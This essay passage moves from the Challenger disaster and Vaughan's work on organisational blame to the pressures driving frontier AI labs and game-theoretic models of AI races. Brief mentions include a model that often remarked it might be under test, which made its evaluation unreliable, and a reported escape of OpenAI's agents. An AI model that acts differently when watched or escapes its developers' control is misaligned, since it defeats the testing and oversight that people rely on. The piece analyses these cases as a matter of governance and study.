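Following the usual practice is not a complete defence against negligence either. In 1928 two tugboats lost the barges they were towing in a storm off New Jersey, after missing weather warnings because they had no working radios. The owners argued that few tugs carried radios. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held them liable anyway, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an obvious precaution. The same reasoning applies to an organisation in which everyone has come to accept a fault.

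The best evidence of carelessness at NASA and Thiokol is that nobody there compared temperature with O-ring damage across all the earlier flights before the Challenger launch. In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998), Vaughan reports that two commission investigators, neither of them an engineer, later did so. The pattern was clear. According to the commission, all four launches below 65°F had damaged O-rings, compared with three of the 20 warmer ones. The booster team had these data and could have made the comparison at any time in 1985, but they had far less chance of doing it well in the few hours before the call. The engineers who opposed the launch were also partly responsible, since Boisjoly said that there had been "no scramble to get temperature data" after the cold flight in January 1985.

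Mulloy and Hardy had less evidence of danger that evening than later accounts suggest. Vaughan found that all but two of the engineers thought Thiokol's analysis was flawed and unlikely to convince managers. By her account, all but one of Thiokol's engineers left the call expecting more damage but not a disaster. Boisjoly remembered it differently, saying that the engineers who opposed the launch assumed a failed joint would make the booster explode at ignition. But the managers knew that Thiokol had never before advised against a launch on the eve of it. They also risked seven lives to avoid a delay of a day or so. Vaughan agrees, with hindsight, that the engineers' concern should have been enough to stop the launch. Demanding numerical proof of danger was therefore a serious error of judgment, and probably a negligent one, even though NASA's usual procedures encouraged it.

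The four Thiokol managers are harder to defend. Structural secrecy can explain why people in Alabama and Florida did not know that the engineers still objected, but these four had just heard the objections. When NASA asked for further comments, any of the four could have mentioned the disagreement. The engineers in the room could have spoken too, but they have a better excuse, because they would have been contradicting their bosses in front of the company's customer.

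Challenger is a poor example of a disaster for which nobody is to blame, because several people had been warned and had the authority to act on the warning. Such cases surely exist, and *Assessing Responsibility*, an essay on the difference between fixing blame and fixing problems, warns that people can become so intent on finding a culprit that they miss them, even though the setting still needs to change.

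### The officials who set the goals

Vaughan's structural account does not clear the people at the top. In "The Trickle-Down Effect", a 1997 article for managers, she wrote that senior officials are "irrevocably responsible" for safety because their decisions about goals, money and staff affect how everyone below them works. NASA's leaders said that safety came first, but their decisions convinced the workforce that the schedule mattered more.

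In her 1998 paper, Vaughan goes further and says that powerful people inside and outside NASA "set up the tragedy". They promised routine, economical flights, handed more work to contractors, and let civilians fly to promote the agency. But she adds that they too meant no harm, and that their decisions seemed normal to them at the time.

This is a problem for her view. If a decision is excusable because it seemed normal to the people who made it, the excuse covers NASA's administrator and Congress as well as the booster team, and nobody is left to hold responsible. Yet she plainly wants to hold the leaders responsible. One possible answer is that the booster team inherited most of its goals and deadlines, while the leaders had chosen those goals and deadlines and could have chosen others. NASA's own Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel had also warned top administrators in 1984 that the shuttle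 was not an operational system.

The leaders have a partial excuse for not knowing about the joint, since they did not work directly on the O-rings and relied on summaries that left out most of the doubt. But they knew the launch targets and the budget, and had good reason to ask whether the two were compatible. Their share of the blame does not clear the people on the call. Lund was still responsible for how he handled Boisjoly's warning, regardless of who had set the flight rate.

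### What punishment leaves in place

Whether people deserve blame is a separate question from whether punishing them would prevent another accident, and Vaughan's 1998 paper is mainly about prevention. Vaughan argues that regulators rely on punishment because they picture offenders as "amoral calculators" who break a rule when the likely gain outweighs the likely penalty. A heavier penalty should stop such people, but people who believe they are following the rules will not think about the penalty.

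The research Vaughan cites gives little support to the idea that offenders calculate before they break rules. Peter Grabosky reviewed 17 cases of misconduct by public bodies and found evidence in only two that anyone had carefully weighed the advantages and disadvantages. David Weisburd and colleagues followed white-collar offenders for more than ten years and found that prison had not deterred them from reoffending. Neither study concerns engineers like those at NASA, and Vaughan acknowledges that researchers know little about how people in organisations decide to break rules.

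She still calls punishment "appropriate", as a way of making people publicly accountable, but argues that it is not enough. The next person in the job will face the same deadlines and inherit the same beliefs about what is safe, while the public thinks the problem is solved. A fine can even make things worse by leaving the organisation with less money. She recommends frequent visits from outside inspectors, who may see what insiders have stopped noticing. She also suggests that regulators hold top administrators to account for their subordinates' actions, even without a "smoking gun", by making them match their goals to their resources.

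Her argument is weaker against penalties for negligence, which can apply even when nobody planned a violation. Such penalties give people a reason to check their work before they become convinced that everything is fine. A manager who expected to answer personally for ignoring the temperature record might have asked someone to plot it. But harsh penalties could also lead people to hide their mistakes, so much would depend on how regulators used them.

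After Challenger, nobody faced criminal charges. Vaughan reports in *System Effects* that the managers responsible for the flawed decisions were transferred by NASA or took early retirement. Mulloy retired in 1986, as did William Lucas, the director of Marshall. Thiokol gave up $10 million in fees but went on making the boosters. Boisjoly, who had tried to stop the launch, was shut out at work after he testified, and he left the company.

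NASA then lost Columbia after different people in the important jobs had treated foam damage as normal for years. Vaughan had warned in her 1996 book that this would happen if NASA changed its staff and kept the same system. The second accident is good evidence that replacing managers is not enough. It is not a clean test, though, because NASA also reorganised its safety offices and changed its launch reviews, and the White House and Congress later cut its budget again.

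Even after Columbia, some NASA administrators still looked for someone to replace. Vaughan spoke to a group of them at headquarters about changing the agency's culture, and afterwards two came up to ask why the solution wasn't to replace two engineers, one from each accident. Both engineers had pressed hard to prevent the accidents, then backed down when managers opposed them.

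## Where the pressure on AI labs comes from

NASA's new managers inherited budgets and deadlines that other people had set. A new chief executive at a frontier lab would inherit its rivals, its investors and its bills for computing power, and would probably feel much the same need to hurry. But these pressures vary in strength, and the labs helped to create several of them.

### Rival products

Google's response to ChatGPT is unusually direct evidence that one lab's release lowered another's standards. OpenAI released the chatbot on 30 November 2022. Google, long the leader in AI research, soon declared a "code red", and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, warned that ChatGPT could threaten the future of Google's search engine (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*). Google had its own chatbot but didn't think it was ready. Pichai said in 2025 that in a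 different world the company would probably have launched it "maybe a few months down the line", since it "still had a lot of issues". Early in 2023, Google's managers planned a "Green Lane" to speed up reviews of whether new AI products were fair and ethical, and proposed to "recalibrate" how much risk the company would accept.

Google took about three years to catch up. By October 2025 its Gemini models had 650 million monthly users, and on 1 December OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a code red of his own. He moved resources to ChatGPT and postponed other projects, including advertising, so in that case some of the work delayed by the rush was commercial.

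OpenAI is also the most recent example of how a weak product hurts a lab's finances. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, relayed a report that the company's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, no higher than two months earlier and about 20 percent below its internal target. OpenAI was struggling to raise $20 billion from investors and expected to burn through $45 billion in cash during the year. But it reportedly had $130 billion in reserve, enough for almost three years at that rate. The company replied that it was still in the "very early stages" of realising the technology's economic potential.

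Most of these figures come from anonymous sources, and annualised revenue is an informal measure. If they are roughly right, OpenAI lost growth and some investors' confidence but was in no immediate danger. The figures don't show that the company should have moved faster, because early users complained about the quality of GPT-6.2, not its timing.

### Investors and computing power

Investors matter so much because a lab has to pay for a model before the model earns anything. Perrigo's 2024 TIME profile, *Inside Anthropic*, reported that Claude 3 had cost between $30 million and $300 million to train. Amodei expected models trained in 2024 to cost about $1 billion, and on that trend the next generation would cost around $10 billion. A lab that disappoints investors once may be unable to afford its next model.

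Anthropic raised $81 billion by selling shares to the public in November 2026, according to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*. In its S-1, the document a company files in the United States before such a sale, it had warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Anthropic also said in the filing that it would lose to its rivals unless it achieved AI that could improve itself, and made clear that it would not slow development on its own, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Companies list risks in these filings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so neither the warning about extinction nor the one about rivals is a careful forecast.

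Shareholders have less power over Anthropic than over most public companies. Its founders hold a special share that largely keeps them in control, so investors could not easily replace them for slowing down. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' interests with the long-term benefit of humanity. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that this might make some investors value the shares less, but by 4 December they were trading 45 percent above the offer price. Anthropic's reputation for safety has also helped it win business customers, according to Fortune's *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'*. But investors have not yet seen the company hold back a major model since the IPO, and they might be less patient if it did.

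The bills for computing power are a stronger pressure. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments at roughly $800 billion, about six times the cash it had on hand. The company will need years of rapid growth to pay for them. The shuttle's high fixed costs similarly gave NASA a reason to fly as often as possible. Anthropic needed some of this computing power to stay at the frontier, but it decided how much to commit to and when.

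### Researchers

Labs also compete for a small number of researchers. Goldman reported that by late 2025 dozens of OpenAI's top researchers had left for Meta or Thinking Machines, a company started by OpenAI's former chief technology officer. Karpf mentioned that competitors offer Anthropic's leading engineers tens or hundreds of millions of dollars.

A lab that stopped building frontier models would probably lose some of the people who most wanted to work on them, but it might keep others, because researchers also leave labs they consider reckless. Amodei and six senior colleagues resigned from OpenAI in late 2020, and he later explained the decision as a matter of trust and shared values. Coxon left Anthropic because he didn't want to contribute to the race. It is hard to say whether a lab that slowed down for safety would lose more researchers than it kept by doing so.

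### Governments and China

Bessent said that the United States couldn't pause because China wouldn't. That is a reason against a national halt, but it doesn't show that any particular American lab has to hurry. If Anthropic stopped training new models for six months, OpenAI and Google could carry on, and the United States might keep its lead. A lab that cites rivalry with China to defend its own pace also has to explain why the other American labs couldn't keep that lead without it.

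The claim that China would refuse to pause is also a prediction, and only a serious offer would test it. Governments have misjudged such races before. The United States began the Manhattan Project partly out of fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb first, but the German programme never came close to building one.

Labs have encouraged officials to think in these terms. Perrigo describes how Amodei and Jack Clark, Anthropic's policy chief, built ties in Washington and urged the government to stay ahead of China. Clark said that underestimating China on AI would be "a chronically stupid thing" and asked for public investment in computing infrastructure. Amodei said the US also needed "reasonable safeguards". Both may have been right about China, but a lab that has lobbied for national urgency can't treat that urgency as purely outside pressure.

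Officials can also slow a lab down. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, OpenAI announced in late June 2026 that the US government had asked it to stagger the release of its newest model to allow time for safety evaluations. Evidently a government that wants to win the race can still accept some delay.

### Treating AI as inevitable

Some American lawmakers have gone further and doubted that anyone could slow AI at all. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analyzed the themes of six hearings on AI oversight held by a Senate subcommittee in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and about 15 hours of testimony. Leach found that industry witnesses often described AI as unstoppable, and that senators did too. William Dally, chief scientist at the chipmaker Nvidia, told the subcommittee that the "AI genie is already out of the bottle", and Senator Cory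 Booker used the same image. Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chair, said of a proposed pause, "I don't think it's going to happen," and compared AI to a gold rush with no rules and few people to enforce any.

Blumenthal was predicting what other people would do, but as a senator he could have proposed the missing rules himself. If lawmakers assume that a pause is impossible, they have no reason to draft one, estimate its cost or ask other countries whether they would join. The lack of a workable plan then looks like proof that a pause was never possible.

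The belief also changes which choices people discuss. Altman told the first hearing that his company could either give society time to come to grips with AI or build a very powerful system in secret and release it all at once. Leach calls this a false dichotomy because both options assume that OpenAI will build the system. Someone who accepts that assumption can still argue about release dates and safeguards, but not about whether to build more slowly or not build some systems at all.

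Leach's evidence that the senators got this belief from industry is weaker. Booker mentioned the genie in the first hearing, but Dally did not testify until the third. Leach also relies on selected quotations and doesn't count how often speakers expressed or disputed the belief. The belief seems to have narrowed the debate without ending it. Blumenthal still wanted strict rules, and in September 2023 he and Senator Josh Hawley proposed that developers of the most advanced models should need a licence.

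### How the founders built the race

On 25 May 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote to Elon Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The email appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. Altman proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI", with a nonprofit to make sure the technology belonged to the world. He promised to support regulation, and a month later he wrote that safety should be "a first-class requirement".

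Altman and Musk started OpenAI because they feared what Google might build, not because a rival product forced them to, but they were soon competing with Google for money and staff. In November 2015 Musk wanted to announce $1 billion in funding instead of $100 million, "to avoid sounding hopeless" beside Google and Facebook. According to Fortune (2024), OpenAI raised less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from other donors as a nonprofit. On launch day that December, Altman heard that DeepMind, Google's London lab, was about to make large counteroffers to everyone at OpenAI. He suggested raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year.

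In February 2016 Musk told his colleagues that it was "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors" and asked for "a high sense of urgency". This may be sensible advice for one company, but it speeds up a race when several companies follow it. Suppose two labs are each two years from a breakthrough, and each assumes the other is only one year away. Both will rush to finish within a year, even though neither has a rival that close.

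OpenAI's disputes then produced more competitors. Musk wanted to be its chief executive, but two other founders objected that he would have too much power, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*. He later started a rival, xAI. Amodei's group founded Anthropic in early 2021. These founders may have had good reasons to distrust their former colleagues, but every new lab gave the existing ones another reason to hurry.

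Anthropic justified joining the race by arguing that someone careful should be at the front of it. At OpenAI, Amodei had helped discover that more data and computing power reliably produce better models, and he concluded that "anyone can build it if they have enough money". Anthropic would build powerful systems to study their dangers, and it would adopt safety rules that competitors might feel pressure to copy, an approach Amodei called a "race to the top".

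Anthropic finished training the first Claude in the summer of 2022 but held it back for more safety testing because Amodei feared that releasing it would set off a race. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, as NDTV reported. Amodei told Perrigo that he suspected waiting had been right, though it was "not totally clear-cut". In February 2026 he called the decision "very commercially expensive", according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026).

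We mostly have Amodei's word for why Anthropic waited. If his account is accurate, it supports the labs' claim that one company's restraint can't prevent a race. But waiting didn't ruin Anthropic, which went on to the largest public share sale in history. The company also didn't stay behind the frontier for long. Claude 3, released in March 2024, was by some measures the most capable AI system available to the public, so other labs had to keep up with Anthropic.

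None of the labs created all the conditions for this race. Google researchers published the basic design behind today's language models in 2017. By late 2022 at least three companies had working chatbots, so if OpenAI had waited, another company would probably have released one before long. Hundreds of millions of people turned out to want them. The United States and China were rivals before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, and would have taken an interest in such a useful technology whoever developed it. If Altman had never sent his email, there would probably still have been a race. It might have started later, with fewer competitors and more time to prepare, but nobody can say how much later.

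### What happened to safety testing

The most visible sign of haste is how little time outside experts get to test a model before its release. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute had tested an early version for three working days. The evaluation company Apollo Research had received its first version on 24 January and a second on 26 January. Anthropic's safety report on the model included statements from both groups. Apollo found no flagrant misbehaviour, but this was weak evidence of good behaviour because the model so often remarked that it might be in a test. Better experiments would have taken a long time to develop, so Apollo declined to give a formal assessment. Anthropic replied that the institute's results largely agreed with its own and that it was still interested in working with Apollo.

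Apollo's difficulty was typical. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), evaluators with three weeks or less can look for obvious weaknesses but usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones. The paper acknowledges that longer access may delay releases. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days, or about four weeks, is appropriate for most serious risks. Anthropic was by then releasing models only a month or two apart, as Mowshowitz noted in *Claude Opus 4.6*, so a four-week wait could take up half or more of that interval. A lab could avoid some of the delay by giving outside evaluators access while its own staff were still working on the model.

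Published testing times have gone up and down rather than falling steadily. miclchen used an AI model to collect the figures for *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, then spot-checked them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had six days with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024, seven with GPT-4.5 in early 2025 and three weeks with GPT-5 that summer. SecureBio, which tests for biological risks, had eight days with GPT-5.5 in April 2026. All of these periods are shorter than the European figure, but many labs never disclose how long testers had, so the list may not be representative.

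The biggest drop in testing time seems to have come before 2025. OpenAI gave testers six months with GPT-4, which it released in March 2023, and they discovered some worrying capabilities only after two months. By April 2025, eight people who worked at OpenAI or tested its models were complaining that they got "just days", according to a Financial Times investigation relayed by TechBriefly (2025). OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient. That month it also released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying the model didn't need one because it was not a frontier model. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, added that other companies had published such reports months late or not at all.

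Competition probably explains much of this, but not every restriction on testers. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to let the UK institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. Ticong (2026) points out in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that only selected American organisations could use the model at all, because it can do sensitive work in cybersecurity and biology. But the institute had tested the previous version under similar restrictions, so the reason for the change is unclear. The British government said the institute still worked closely with Anthropic.

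More time for testing just before release would not solve everything either. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that pre-release tests could not have caught the escape of OpenAI's agents in July, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants outside evaluators to work inside the labs with the same access as employees. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, but Mowshowitz judged in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that the agreements fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

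All this testing depends on the labs' goodwill. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, says in Axios's *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that evaluators "have to stay on their good side". If a law required the same tests of every lab, a careful lab would no longer lose ground by allowing them. *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, also from Axios, reports that Alex Bores, a New York state assembly member, has accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states. OpenAI said it was working on safeguards that governments had not yet required, including a policy for reporting serious incidents. But if Bores is right, the company has helped keep labs that test more thoroughly at a competitive disadvantage.

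Rivalry also limits what evaluators can tell the public. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR access to confidential evidence about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could "accelerate other AI developers". That may well be true, but without the evidence, outsiders have to take much of the assessment on trust.

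## When a race leaves a lab no better option

A lab under heavy pressure to hurry may still do better by going slowly. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, helps show when this is true.

A player's best reply is the choice that serves that player best, given what the others do. A dominant strategy is the best reply to everything the others might do, so a player who has one doesn't need to guess their plans. In a prisoner's dilemma, both players have a dominant strategy, but both end up worse off by following it than if neither had. Two shops may be in this position with advertising. Whatever the other does, each shop gets more customers by advertising than by not advertising, but if both advertise, the customers stay where they were and both shops have paid for the adverts.

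In an assurance game, also called a stag hunt, each player's best choice is to do whatever the other does. Two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, while either can catch a hare alone. Each would rather hunt the stag if the other will, but a hunter who tries it alone catches nothing. The game is easy to mistake for a prisoner's dilemma, but they differ in what a player would do if certain that the other will hold back. The player would hold back too in an assurance game, but would take advantage of the other's restraint in a prisoner's dilemma.

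People who say that competition leaves a lab no choice usually have a prisoner's dilemma in mind. In an assurance game, the lab's problem is instead that it doesn't know what its rivals will do.

### Two labs and a prize

Suppose two equally capable labs compete for a market worth 100. Each can be careful or fast. If they make the same choice, they get 50 each. If one is fast and the other careful, the fast lab gets 80 and the careful one 20. A disaster would cost each lab L, in the same units as the market's value. The chance of a disaster is 2 percent if both labs are careful, 15 percent if one is fast, and 20 percent if both are fast.

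A lab's expected result is its share of the market minus the chance of disaster times L, the loss from a disaster. If its rival is careful, a lab that speeds up gains 30 and adds 13 percentage points to the risk. Speeding up is then worthwhile if 0.13 × L is less than 30, or L is below about 231. If the rival is already fast, the lab still gains 30 by speeding up, but it adds only 5 percentage points of risk because the rival has already created most of the danger. Speeding up is then worthwhile if L is below 600.

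When L is below 231, each lab does best by going fast whatever the other does, so the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma. Between 231 and 600, each does best by matching the other, so they are in an assurance game. Above 600, each does best by slowing down, whether or not its rival does. The table gives the results for one lab at two values of L.

| This lab | Its rival | Market share | Chance of disaster | Result if L = 100 | Result if L = 400 |
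|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 50 | 2% | 48 | 42 |
| Fast | Careful | 80 | 15% | 65 | 20 |
| Careful | Fast | 20 | 15% | 5 | −40 |
| Fast | Fast | 50 | 20% | 30 | −30 |

When L is 100, a lab does better by being fast whatever its rival does, so both are fast and each gets 30, although each would get 48 if both were careful. When L is 400, a lab with a careful rival gets 42 by being careful and only 20 by being fast. If its rival is fast, the lab loses 30 by being fast too and 40 by being careful.

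A lab also needs less trust in its rival before slowing down if it thinks a disaster would be worse (a higher L). With L at 400, being careful is the better bet if the lab thinks there is more than about a 31 percent chance that its rival will be careful too. With L at 300, that chance must be more than about 63 percent.

The numbers are invented, so 231 and 600 can't be applied to real companies. But the three ranges stay in the same order whenever speeding up brings the same gain against a careful rival as against one that is already fast, and adds more risk when the rival is careful.

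### What a lab's own warnings imply

Whether competition forces a lab to move fast therefore depends partly on how bad its leaders think a disaster would be. Executives who say that AI could kill everyone are giving L a very high value, which weakens their claim that competition leaves them no choice.

A company that cared only about profit could avoid this conclusion. Its shareholders can't lose more than the company is worth, so even a disaster that destroyed it might cost them no more than the 50 or 80 it hoped to earn. Such a company would always be in the lowest range. But executives who made this argument would be admitting that they don't count other people's deaths, and the leaders of the frontier labs say the opposite.

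They could better reply that their own speed adds little to the danger. If a single fast lab raised the risk from 2 percent to only 3 percent, speeding up against a careful rival would benefit a lab until L reached 3,000. They could also reply that winning would be worth far more than a share of the market. *The AI race is not a prisoner’s dilemma*, a 2026 forum post by a philosophy teacher, shows how these judgments combine when two players choose whether to build superintelligence. The game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt once the probability of disaster exceeds W/(W + D), where W is how good winning would be and D is how bad disaster would be. The threshold is 10 percent if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad.

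Amodei and Musk have both put the probability at 10 percent or more, so they need to value victory very highly to count as trapped. Some people do value it that highly. A commenter on the same post pointed out that an individual might see fast progress as the difference between dying of old age and living more or less forever. With that much at stake personally, W could be as large as D, and the threshold would rise to 50 percent. The executive's claim to be trapped would then hold up, but their motives would look much worse.

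Lab leaders' statements about a joint pause fit an assurance game better than a prisoner's dilemma, though not perfectly. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts that in January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Amodei said "I would prefer that" but added that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Amodei's preference doesn't settle which game he is in, because players in a prisoner's dilemma also prefer joint restraint to a joint race. The two games differ in whether a lab would still hold back once its rivals had slowed down, and Hassabis came closer to saying that he would.

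### More rivals, and more information about them

The best-known formal model of an AI race comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, which is partly luck, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, so it can give up safety bit by bit. The team with the highest score, calculated as capability minus safety, wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70 percent chance of working and a 30 percent chance of causing disaster for everyone.

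A team scores 1 if it succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team scores 1 minus its "enmity". Enmity ranges from 0, for a team that doesn't mind who wins, to 1, for a team that thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The model's solution is the set of safety levels at which no team could do better by changing only its own.

The table applies their formulas to teams with an enmity of 1, for a race with a range of possible capability twice as wide as the range of safety.

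| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams make the race more dangerous here because a team suffers from its own carelessness only if it wins. With five teams, each expects to win less often, so it expects to lose less by cutting safety, while cutting safety still gives it the same advantage over the others. But if teams know only their own capability and differ widely in it, adding more of them can make the winner safer, because the winner is then more likely to be a strong team that didn't need to cut safety.

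Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information about capability can lead teams to take more risks. A team that knows it is weak has reason to take big risks. When everyone's capability is public, the leader can take only as many precautions as its lead allows, so it gives up almost all of them when a rival is just behind. Teams that know nothing about their positions have neither of these reasons to take risks.

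Enmity matters as much as either factor. When five teams don't know any team's capability, including their own, halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 cuts the chance of disaster from 60 percent to 20 percent. Much as in the two-lab example, the danger depends on how bad losing seems compared with disaster. Many AI researchers fear that disaster would be far worse than losing to a bitter enemy, but the model doesn't allow for that possibility.

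### What later models add

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, everyone chooses once and nobody can react, whereas real labs can watch one another and change course. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible when the leading firm's capabilities exceed what that research can make safe. Fudenberg and Koh found the same three ranges of risk as in the two-lab example. When the risk is low, only racing is stable. When it is intermediate, either racing or holding back can be stable, and when it is high, only holding back is. The firms in this model care only about their own profits. Holding back would be easier to sustain if they also counted some of society's losses.

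Their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin*, examines how trust affects whether two firms stop racing. Each firm suspects that the other might be a type that never stops, and learns only after a delay whether the other has stopped. With little trust, both race until disaster strikes. With intermediate trust, they may either stop immediately or race to disaster. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

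Knowing that a rival has stopped gives a leader a reason to stop too, while knowing that a rival is close behind gives it a reason to cut corners. This difference can explain the apparent conflict with Armstrong and colleagues, who found that information made things worse. But if firms can detect a stop quickly, each may prefer to wait for the other to stop first. In the later paper, though, Fudenberg and Koh show that the longer a firm can hide its progress, the larger the lead it can build before its rival responds, which makes cheating more tempting.

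Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to estimate how much competition speeds up the labs. In the main example, three labs race from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that beats top human experts in every field. They take 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If a common rule set the pace that was best for all three, they would take 69 months and the chance would fall to about 4 percent.

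Labs in this model would race even at a 75 percent risk of catastrophe because each stands to lose only its own stake in the business and ignores the damage it does to the other labs' stakes. They therefore resemble the company that cares only about profit. Gan also finds that adding labs makes each one race harder, and that one lab's restraint achieves much less than a rule for all, because its rivals slow down only partly. This gives some support to the labs' argument against acting alone, although one lab's restraint still has some effect.

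However, the model can't show that real labs are trapped. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose the reward for getting ahead that would make the labs race at that speed. The result is therefore a possible explanation for such a race, if one is happening. In the baseline case, removing the contest for the prize closes more than 90 percent of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule. One way to remove it would be for every lab to publish its discoveries immediately, so that nobody could get ahead, but real labs keep their discoveries secret because they want to get ahead.

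### Grace's case that AI may not be an arms race

Grace (2022) makes a similar argument in *Let's think about slowing down AI* by comparing three games. In an ordinary arms race, a player loses 1 unit by building weapons but takes 10 from the other by building alone, so each does best by building. In a "suicide race", anyone who builds destroys everything, so a rival's plans give nobody a reason to join in. In an intermediate game, building has a 50 percent chance of destroying everything, and each player does best by copying the other, as in a stag hunt.

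Grace also argues, more surprisingly, that slowing down can be the best response even to a rival who is racing. In one example, the rival spends nothing on safety and is somewhat more likely to use a successful AI badly. An unsafe AI has only a 7 percent chance of causing doom, and a player who puts all their effort into safety gives up any chance of winning. But half the benefit of that safety work also reaches the rival. Under these assumptions, the player should still put everything into safety, because making the rival's AI safer is worth more than a chance of winning with an unsafe one. The result depends on the rival using the research, and Grace concedes that the rival might not. She argues only that it is far from obvious that going fast is best, not that going slowly always is.

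In a 2023 essay for TIME, Grace compared AI developers to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by stepping carefully, but one person thinks, "I bet I can sprint more carefully than Bob". That person may be right and still break the ice. The analogy fits labs that justify their speed by saying they are more careful than their rivals, because a lab can be more careful than its rivals and still move too fast to be safe.

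People may build AI as fast as they can even when their interests favour going slowly, so the labs' speed doesn't show that their incentives reward racing. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, compares this to a group of champions who play chess at an event where all the prizes are for checkers, because they have misunderstood what they could win. This matters because AI developers use the supposed race to justify imposing large risks on others and giving up on persuading rivals to slow down. Both justifications require incentives that reward racing.

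### The case for racing between states

Losing to another company usually means losing customers, but some people think a country could lose far more. They argue that the first country to control artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the best people at every kind of mental work, could gain a decisive strategic advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined this as a technological lead large enough to allow "complete world domination". If the first country gained such a lead, any country that came second might never recover.

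Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case in 2024, warning that "being months behind on AGI could mean being permanently left behind" and that any treaty would be unstable because a country could quickly break out of it. The writer Hunter Ash added in 2026 that nuclear deterrence is a poor model for AGI. A country can keep nuclear weapons unused and threaten to retaliate with them, but those who fear AGI most think building it is the same as using it. On that view, a country that held back from building it would have nothing to retaliate with.

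The two-lab example shows how strong this argument can be. Suppose L is 400, but a careful player with a fast rival is conquered and loses 300 instead of keeping 20. Being careful is still the best reply to a careful rival, since those payoffs haven't changed. But because the loss is heavier, a player now needs to be about 94 percent sure its rival will be careful before it does the same, up from 31 percent. If winning is also worth 800 instead of 80, going fast is the best reply even to a careful rival until L reaches about 5,800, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma again.

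*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) goes further and concludes that players will race however large the catastrophe would be. Both sides suffer the same disaster whoever causes it, so its size doesn't affect the comparison between moving first and waiting. This is a real challenge to the lesson of the worked example, but it depends on the strong assumption that somebody will race whatever happens. If the risk in that example were already 20 percent with only one fast lab, a second fast lab would add no risk, and a lab with a racing rival would do better to race too, at any L. But two careful labs would still have reason to stay careful once L passed about 167.

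Other models of rivalry between states make similar assumptions. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) for the research organisation RAND, finds that cooperation becomes more stable when countries think the downsides of hurrying outweigh the advantage of being first. But it assumes that exactly one country will develop AGI, so its basic model leaves out the possibility that both decide not to.

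*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two countries that can each race or pause, and allows one to be ahead. When the two are nearly level and the feared harm from losing control is low, both race. If the feared harm is higher, each will pause if it trusts the other to, and if it is very high, both pause regardless. In a fourth case, the leader is frightened enough to pause, but the country behind sees a chance to overtake it and races. Reassurance doesn't help then, because the country behind would race even if it were sure the leader would pause.

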